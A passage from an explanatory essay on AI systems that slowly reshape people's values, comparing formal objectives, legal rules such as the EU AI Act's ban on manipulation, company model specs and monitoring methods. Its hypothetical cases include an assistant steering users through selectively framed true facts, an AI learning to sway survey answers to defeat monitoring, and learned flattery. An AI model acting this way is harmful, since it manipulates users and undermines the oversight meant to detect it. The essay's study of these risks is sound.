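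None of the methods stopped the drift. In this simulation, people grow more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that picked articles at random changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it showed people the same topics more often. Removing an incentive to influence people does not remove accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens at once if pressed in the right places but survives any amount of knocking about.

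Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. But the content a person finds most interesting may also be what would radicalise them, so an AI could radicalise them just by being helpful. The experiment on X's feed could not show whether users' opinions changed because of an incentive or as a side effect, and a path-specific objective would address only the incentive.

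Such restrictions are also difficult to apply in practice, because experiments can't generally isolate the effect that runs through one causal path beyond a single step. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people would have developed.

### What "no AI" means once AI is everywhere

All these baselines require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution wherever it is hard to say what doing nothing would involve. A comparison group could provide a rough estimate for a new app with a few thousand users, but no such group exists for an AI that serves a whole society for decades.

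"No AI" could mean a world without this particular system but with all the others. Each system would then treat the others' influence as something that would have happened anyway. If a thousand assistants each nudged people slightly towards easy pleasures, each could compare the actual world with one containing only the other 999 and find that it had changed almost nothing.

It could also mean a world with no AI at all. In 2026 most adults remember such a world, so one can at least guess what they would have come to value in it. By 2060 one would have to guess about people who grew up without AI tutors, AI-assisted medicine or jobs shaped by AI, with nobody like that to study. Some of the people alive by then would exist only because of policies an AI had recommended, so the world without AI would contain no version of them whose values could serve as a standard.

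Switching a system off is not neutral either. Someone who has relied on an assistant for ten years would change if it stopped, perhaps more than if it continued. Farquhar and colleagues' idea of a trusted default policy avoids some of this disruption because the default can be a modest version of the service. Their news simulation used random recommendations as the default, which would not be acceptable in a school. Designers would have to defend whatever default they chose, and their choice would determine which changes in people are attributed to the AI.

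### Serving the goal people would have given

Armstrong and colleagues apply the same idea to an AI that learns its goal while pursuing it. Designers choose a default policy, and the AI serves whichever reward function it would have learned by following that policy. Because the designers fix the default in advance, the AI's actions can't change which reward function that is. In the paper's terms, this makes any learning process "uninfluenceable".

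They tested the repair on the grid where an agent can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the repaired agent's objective was to follow the answer she would give. The two agents earned the following rewards, measured by her answer.

| What the parents will say | Ordinary agent | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
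| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first two cases, the repaired agent does better because it knows what the mother would say and acts on it without asking. The third result depends partly on the designers' choice of the mother as the default. The ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer, and loses marks when he disagrees with the mother. If the designers had made the father the default, the ordinary agent would have been asking the right parent.

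A repaired agent can still have a strong incentive to get information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate people forcefully to find out what they would have said. It may also ignore a correction that people actually make if they wouldn't have made it under the default policy. The second problem matters a good deal for moral change, because people in a world with AI learn some things they could not have learned in the default world.

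Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the repair with the agent that ignores updates. The AI would serve the counterfactual goal, but its plans would not take into account changes to the procedure that works out that goal. If the procedure caused problems, people could replace it and the AI would have no reason to resist. Armstrong and colleagues stress that designers would first have to define many things rigorously, even what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

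### Idealised values

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should serve humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together. If θ\* denotes these idealised values, the AI maximises the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ\*). Lowering people's actual standards does not increase this sum. The AI also needn't preserve today's prejudices, since better-informed people might abandon them.

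Carroll and colleagues group this approach with every other that privileges one set of values, and doubt that anyone could find the right set. An idealised person doesn't exist, so nobody can ask them what they value. They cite the philosopher Roderick Firth, whose "ideal observer" would have to be omniscient. The alternative is to start from what people say and correct for their biases, but earlier work has shown that it is impossible in general to learn both people's biases and their preferences from their behaviour. The heroin example shows what can happen when the correction is wrong.

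Even the right θ\* would not stop an AI from changing people. If Derek's idealised self still wanted the poems written, the AI would make the actual Derek miserable. Carroll and colleagues also suspect that there may be no single right θ\*, since a person's different selves may disagree.

The idealisation also has to start from some group of people's values. If it starts from those of people alive today, it captures present values but leaves room for reflection, which is close to the proposal to fix present higher-order values. If it starts again from each generation, an AI that shapes a generation also shapes what its idealised members would want, unless reflection reliably leads people to the same values however they were shaped.

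### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose giving each of a person's possible selves a veto. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as well as inaction (π₀) under every set of values θ the person could come to hold. Formally, EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every reachable θ, where EU is the expected total score. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other passing policy can beat for some selves without doing worse for others. Pettigrew's weighted average lets one self outvote another, which gives an AI a reason to shape the self that prevails. The AI has much less to gain from this when every self has a veto.

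In Bob's case, only inaction satisfies the rule. If the AI shows him conspiracy content on *n* of *H* steps, natural Bob rates the plan at 10(*H* − *n*) − 100*n* = 10*H* − 110*n*, and he rates inaction at 10*H*. Any plan with *n* above zero therefore fails, however highly the conspiracy theorist would have rated it. The same figures apply to Diana and her personal trainer, so the rule also forbids the nudge that gets her off the sofa.

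The rule counts every self the AI could produce, including those it could produce only by behaving terribly. If a campaign of persuasion could turn a patient into someone who hates medicine, that possible person can veto treating the actual patient. The better an AI is at changing people, the more such selves there are, and the less it is allowed to do for anyone. Excluding the selves that nobody should become would fix this, but somebody would then have to decide which selves those are, which the rule was meant to avoid.

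The rule can also be too permissive. It lets the AI frighten Charlie about dehydration because each possible Charlie, asked separately, would rather drink two units of water than one. None of them is asked to compare being calm with being anxious, so the anxiety never counts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to score a move from one set of values to another, as a meta-preference would.

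### How the objectives compare

Many of these objectives avoid rewarding manufactured values, but most of them cause lock-in or may lead the AI to withhold help. Only the constraint completely rules out accidental influence, and it does so by preventing the AI from doing most of what people would build it to do.

| Objective | Rewards making people easier to satisfy? | Causes lock-in? | Forbids useful help? |
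|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling target, for comparison | Yes | Not usually | No |
| Initial values | Not if the AI reads them correctly | Yes | No, but help people value only later earns nothing |
| Today's values, with the update foreseen | No | Yes | No |
| Today's values, with the update ignored | No | Where plans depend on what people do | No |
| No-AI baseline as the standard | No | Partly, since growth with the AI's help doesn't count | No |
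| No-AI baseline as a constraint | No | No | Yes, nearly all of it |
| Path-specific objective | No | If designers hold values at today's reading | No, but benefits that come through changed values earn nothing |
| Counterfactual repair | No | Partly, since it may ignore real corrections | No |
| Idealised values | No | If the idealisation is wrong | No |
| Veto for every possible self | Only if no possible self objects | No | Yes, if any possible self objects |

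## Restrictions on the means of influence

Designers or lawmakers could leave the AI's target open to change but restrict how the AI may change it, instead of fixing whose values count. Examples include Russell's suggestion that machines learn people's meta-preferences, laws against manipulation, and the rules AI companies write for their own models.

### Three people who came to love jazz

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* (2023), a series of online essays, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that an AI can fail people by changing their values illegitimately or by preventing them from changing their values legitimately. Legitimacy here depends only on how the values change. Whether the new values are good is a separate question, which is confusing because a person's standards change along with their values. Ammann takes the word from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures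 of institutions.

Her examples are three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members appreciate it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system recommends one jazz video after another, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

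Ammann thinks the difference is how far each person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel chose to start and could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then took away her ability to direct what followed. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the videos came from a system that serves a company's interests and may encourage compulsive use.

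Daniel's case also helps with Russell's puzzle about why anyone would choose to change their preferences. Ammann borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea that people can act on a value they only partly grasp. Daniel already has some sense of what his friend hears in the music, so he isn't setting out to replace one preference with another that he now rejects.

An AI assistant would rarely treat people the way the cult treats Elsa. Its influence would look more like that of Finley's recommender, the case Ammann's test leaves undecided.

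### Changes that nobody can stop halfway

One reader of the essays compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. A person might want such a change now, and still want it after learning much more, even though they could not stop it once it began. The reader concluded that an illegitimate change can still be acceptable.

Ammann saw the appeal of this but didn't want to rely on what a better-informed version of the person would approve, because there might be several such versions and nobody knows what they would accept. She admitted that her standard would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She accepted this because she thought giving up on legitimacy risked much worse outcomes.

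The bridge case can meet one of her two conditions without the other, since someone can freely choose a process that they can't stop. Patients do this when they agree to a general anaesthetic. One could therefore let people give up the ability to stop, provided they decide in advance and know what they are agreeing to. But an AI that gains from the change would then have a reason to persuade them to agree.

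Another reader doubted that any simple test could identify illegitimate influence. People who join a new social group take on its values, at first as a pretence and later in earnest, and nobody minds. A ban on physical interference with the brain would rule out an iron rod through the skull, but it would also rule out antidepressants, which many people are glad to take. If drugs were allowed when taken voluntarily, a patient might take one without knowing that it will make them psychotic. Even someone fully informed might accept a million dollars for a pill that makes them slightly more murderous, which would make them more willing to take the next one.

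The last example is the hardest for Ammann, because the person chooses each pill and can stop after any of them, but along the way they lose the wish to stop. An AI that makes people easier to satisfy could work the same way, leaving them free to quit at every stage but less and less likely to want to. Ammann says that self-direction doesn't settle every case and calls her account a starting point.

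### Keeping people from changing

The second of Ammann's risks is a form of lock-in. She builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which putting a value into explicit terms makes people worse at improving it. People notice what they value, so once a school measures learning by grade averages, teachers and pupils focus on whatever raises grades and notice less of everything else, such as curiosity. This makes it harder for them to see what the measure leaves out and correct it.

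An AI could make this worse by being good at its job. A human recruiter might meet an unusual applicant and realise that the firm had been looking for the wrong thing. An AI that screens applications by the firm's written criteria would be more likely to reject that applicant. Likewise, an assistant that suggests hobbies to fit what someone already likes may keep them from finding one they would have come to love.

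Ammann argues that this is a harm because people should be free to shape their own lives. She also adapts John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty, reasoning that people have often been wrong about what matters and so should protect their ability to change their minds.

Her position therefore demands more than a ban on influence. An assistant that never introduced George to anything unfamiliar would fail him, even though it left his values alone. On her account, it should probably offer him something unfamiliar and let him decide whether to continue with it.

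### Five limits on an AI's influence

A designer would need something closer to a formula than Ammann gives. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran describe an AI that maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over a whole period, but may choose only among plans that respect certain limits, which they call meta-preferences. They propose five, and the last column of the table applies each to an AI that gives people easily satisfied values.

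| Limit | What it requires of the AI | Does it prevent manufactured values? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict among a person's wants, goals, commitments and values low | No, and it may favour them |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave the person satisfied, at the end, with how things went | No, if the person comes to approve |
| Bounded influence | Keep preferences close to those a baseline would have produced | Yes, beyond the permitted distance |
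| Epistemic integrity | Avoid increasing factual error in beliefs that shape preferences | Only if the AI relies on such errors |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep options open when it is unclear what the person wants | Partly |

Inner coherence limits the sum of γᵗ*D*(θₜ, *s*ₜ) over time, where *D* measures how strongly the layers of a person's preferences disagree in situation *s*ₜ, and γ can make later conflicts count for less. In one of the paper's examples, a parent works long hours to support a family and ends up neglecting it. The proposed remedy is to revise the career goal so that it serves the family again. But the sum would fall just as far if the AI weakened the parent's attachment to the family. If that attachment is harder to satisfy than the career goal, an AI trying to save effort would prefer to weaken the attachment.

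Under the limit on beliefs, the expected error in each belief that shapes a person's preferences must not rise from one step to the next. The limit applies to factual beliefs, not to moral disagreement. It is included because false beliefs can distort what people want. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about how to learn could depend on mistaken folk theories, and that these preferences changed once somebody corrected the theories.

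Taken literally, this limit is too strict because it has no baseline. If Harriet picks up a false belief from a neighbour, her error has risen, regardless of who caused it. An AI could comply only by correcting her or keeping her away from the neighbour. Comparing her errors with those she would have made without the AI would fix this, but it would require another baseline.

The empowerment requirement applies when the AI is unsure what a person wants, or when the person's wants conflict or keep changing. The AI should then protect the person's ability to shape their own future, including their ability to revise their beliefs and preferences. Kanwal and Tran don't write this requirement as an equation. It would be a useful defence while the AI knows little about someone. But it weakens as the AI becomes more certain, and people with a few simple, stable wants are easy to be certain about.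 An AI that simplified what people want would therefore also weaken the requirement.

### When the final self is the judge

Reflective endorsement is the limit that sounds most like a safeguard against unwanted influence. It requires *D*(τ; θ_*T*) ≤ ε, where *D* is the person's regret, τ is everything that happened to them and to their preferences, θ_*T* is their preferences at the end, and ε is the most regret designers will tolerate. Regret is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative.

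In one hypothetical example, an AI can make Bob a conspiracy theorist for as long as it keeps showing him conspiracy content. This example has three plans to compare.

| Plan | Who Bob is at the end | His verdict | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | His natural self | No regret | Yes |
| Show him the content, then stop early enough for him to recover | His natural self | Strong regret | No |
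| Show him the content until the end | A conspiracy theorist | No regret | Yes |

The limit rules out temporary influence but allows permanent influence, so an AI that had already begun to change Bob could comply by making sure he never recovered.

Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require approval throughout a period of time. If the period began before the AI had any influence, natural Bob would have to approve too, and the third plan would fail. But the requirement might also rule out reluctantly taking up exercise and later being glad of it, because the formula doesn't distinguish a reluctant exerciser's early objections from Bob's.

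Bounded influence is the only one of the five that closes this gap directly. It limits Δ(*t*), the difference between people's expected preferences and the baseline at time *t*. Δ(*t*) must never exceed a maximum δ, and its sum over the whole period must stay within a budget *B*.

Suppose most people in a country plan their holidays with the same AI assistant, which has learned that people who stay near home are easier to please. Everything it tells them is true, but it mentions airport delays early and describes the local lakes particularly well. People enjoy their holidays, but each year the share who want to travel abroad falls by one percentage point relative to the baseline. After thirty years, the gap is 30 points.

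A limit on speed, say one point a year, would allow all of this. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as such a limit, but in their formula it applies to the gap itself, which is much better protection against slow change. If δ is 5 points, the assistant has to stop in year five. The budget also discourages lasting changes, because a gap counts again every year it persists. If *B* is 100, the assistant can keep going for thirteen years, which uses 1 + 2 + … + 13 = 91. Even if it then held the gap at 13 points, it would exceed the budget the following year.

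The formula still has three weaknesses. It limits how far the AI may move people but not in which direction, so an AI trying to save resources would use its whole allowance to make people easier to satisfy, in holidays and in everything else. It also compares expected preferences, so opposite changes can cancel out. Harriet's matched hosts would pass because, before the lottery, they give her the same even chance of preferring the city or the country as random hosts would. Finally, if designers calculate each generation's baseline from parents the AI has already influenced, the AI can move every generation another 5 points.

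The paper warns that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. It doesn't specify how large the limits should be or how to measure them, but suggests that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. The holiday assistant would then face strict limits because almost everyone uses it, even though each answer has a tiny effect.

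### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses AI that relies on subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban covers only techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The techniques must also lead people to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

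The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. All the conditions must hold at once, with a plausible causal link between them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts that link as a separate condition.

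Under the guidelines, the ban can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate people. It can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because using them earned good ratings from users. The chatbots trained on simulated users' feedback fit this description quite well. However, the European Commission does not count a technique as purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

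The ban does not cover what the guidelines call lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to decide. Consent can also matter, as when a language course uses subliminal techniques on learners who know about them and have agreed. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds exceptions for medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, and states that lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

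The holiday assistant might well meet the first condition. It never lies, but the guidelines cite consumer cases in which the Court of Justice held that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a distorting way. They also say that an informed decision includes understanding how the AI may affect one's behaviour. The assistant's users don't know that it is steering them, so its influence would be hard to classify as lawful persuasion.

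The later conditions are harder to meet. The guidelines require a substantial effect on an average person's decisions, and no single answer about airports has one. After twenty years, a family that stays at home is acting on its own settled preference, with accurate information about the alternatives. A regulator would have to show that thousands of earlier answers produced that preference.

Even then, the influence may cause no significant harm. The European Commission mentions physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and someone content with a holiday by a lake suffers none of these. Its guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, which falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to harm them significantly. Few would object to that result, but the same reasoning could exempt an AI that made people want fewer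 expensive things.

The guidelines do allow regulators to consider how many people a system affects, how long the effects last, and how they add up. In *Regulating the Unseen*, an article about disinformation, Denemark (2025) calls the law's term "significant harm" ambiguous. A court could therefore decide that losing control over one's values is a serious psychological harm. But the guidelines say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

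Children have somewhat better protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it doesn't require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines mention that services which keep children dependent on them could shape the children's values, and set a lower threshold for harm to children than to adults. A truthful tutor that slowly made its pupils easy to please would still be a difficult case, because the regulator would have to show that it had exploited their age and harmed them.

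The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists two new bans, on sexual images of people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, and no change to the ban on manipulation. Both new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

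A change to enforcement may matter more for slow influence. The EU's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand information and carry out inspections, which gives it access that the outside researchers who studied X's algorithm lacked.

### What AI companies ask of their models

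AI companies also write rules for how their models should treat people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises one such set of rules, under which models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The holiday assistant would break the rule against steering if a habit learned in training counts as an agenda. A developer who read the assistant's answers one at a time might see only a reasonable choice of facts in each.

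OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, sets out a principle that may offer more protection. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. They should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of priority. A model that isn't trying to maximise anyone's satisfaction over decades has no long-term reason to change what people want. But this protects people only if training makes models behave as the principle says, and training can also produce behaviour that OpenAI didn't ask for, such as the flattery GPT-4o learned in 2025.

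Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends for its model Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training, and says that Claude may not always live up to it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes its passages on honesty, which ask Claude to be truthful, transparent and non-manipulative, among other things. According to these passages, honesty matters even more in Claude's case because its influence on society differs from any human's, a reason that bears directly on slow steering.

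The holiday assistant would pass a test of truthfulness. Transparency would be a stricter test, because the assistant would have to tell people that it preferred them to stay at home. But it can disclose only what it can detect in itself, and both it and its makers might miss a slight preference for mentioning airport delays.

Microsoft's approach puts more weight on control. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) ranks human control above a model's capability and above finishing a task, and it requires models to accept being shut down. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft was published in September and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027.

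The ability to shut a system down is similar to Ammann's condition that people can stop a change. It would help people who noticed what the holiday assistant was doing and disliked it. But nobody in the example wants to switch the assistant off, and each year they have less reason to. Shutdown protects people's values only while they still hold enough of those values to want to use it.

However well they are drafted, rules for a model's conduct can also miss steering that shows up only in the total over millions of people and many years. Someone could check every conversation against the rules and find nothing wrong. The steering may not even come from a single model. In a discussion of her essays, Ammann suggested that an economy run largely by AI could push people's values in a profitable direction without any one system planning it. Each company could then truthfully report that its own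 assistant had followed the rules.

### What monitoring would need

Detecting this kind of influence would require population-wide measurements and, first of all, a baseline. A company could introduce an assistant in some regions years before others, or give a random group of users a plainer version. These comparisons become less reliable as the assistant spreads, because people in the comparison group talk to people outside it. If the holiday assistant's users stop travelling and tell friends in the comparison group about the lakes, those friends' preferences will shift too, and the comparison will underestimate the assistant's influence.

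Ammann discusses performative power, a measure Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2022 of how much a company's algorithm can change its users' behaviour. A regulator could use it to decide which companies to watch. But as a commenter on her essays pointed out, it measures how far a company can shift people in one step, so it would miss an assistant whose influence builds up over thousands of small steps.

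The second requirement is time. Suppose an assistant shifts some value by 0.02 standard deviations a year. To detect the shift after one year, researchers would need about 20,000 people in each of two groups for the difference between them to be twice its standard error. After ten years the difference would be 0.2 standard deviations, and 200 people in each group would be enough. A modest panel that answers the same questions for a decade can therefore reveal a shift that would be barely detectable in a very large one-year study, but only after the shift has happened.

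The survey questions would have to cover lasting values as well as opinions, and researchers should compare the answers with what people do. Researchers would also have to keep the results out of the AI's training, because an assistant rewarded for keeping survey answers steady might learn to influence how people answer surveys. Nguyen's worry applies here too, since any fixed list of questions will leave out some things people care about, and those could change without anyone noticing.

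Auditors then have to judge the results, and they will probably use the same assistants as everyone else. If their values have moved with the population's, a shift towards quiet holidays will look like progress to them. Auditors from another country, or from communities that use little AI, might see it differently. Written judgements from before the assistant arrived would also help, as evidence of what people once thought rather than as a standard they must keep. None of these checks is neutral. People who avoid AI are unusual in other ways, and present-day auditors would still have to interpret the older documents.

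It may be more practical to give auditors questions that don't depend on their approval of the outcome. Ammann's account suggests asking whether people knew the system might change them, whether they could have stopped it, and whether those who tried succeeded.

Auditors could also check whether the changes made people's values easier for the system to satisfy. There is no obvious reason for people's tastes in food, travel, friendship and politics to move together towards whatever an AI can most easily supply. If they did so faster among heavy users than among light ones, that would be a warning sign, even to an auditor who liked all the new tastes. It wouldn't be proof, because people who are already easy to please may use such systems more, and scarcity or changing fashions can also shift tastes towards things that are easy to supply. But it would give regulators a reason to use their inspection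 powers to find out what the system's training had rewarded.
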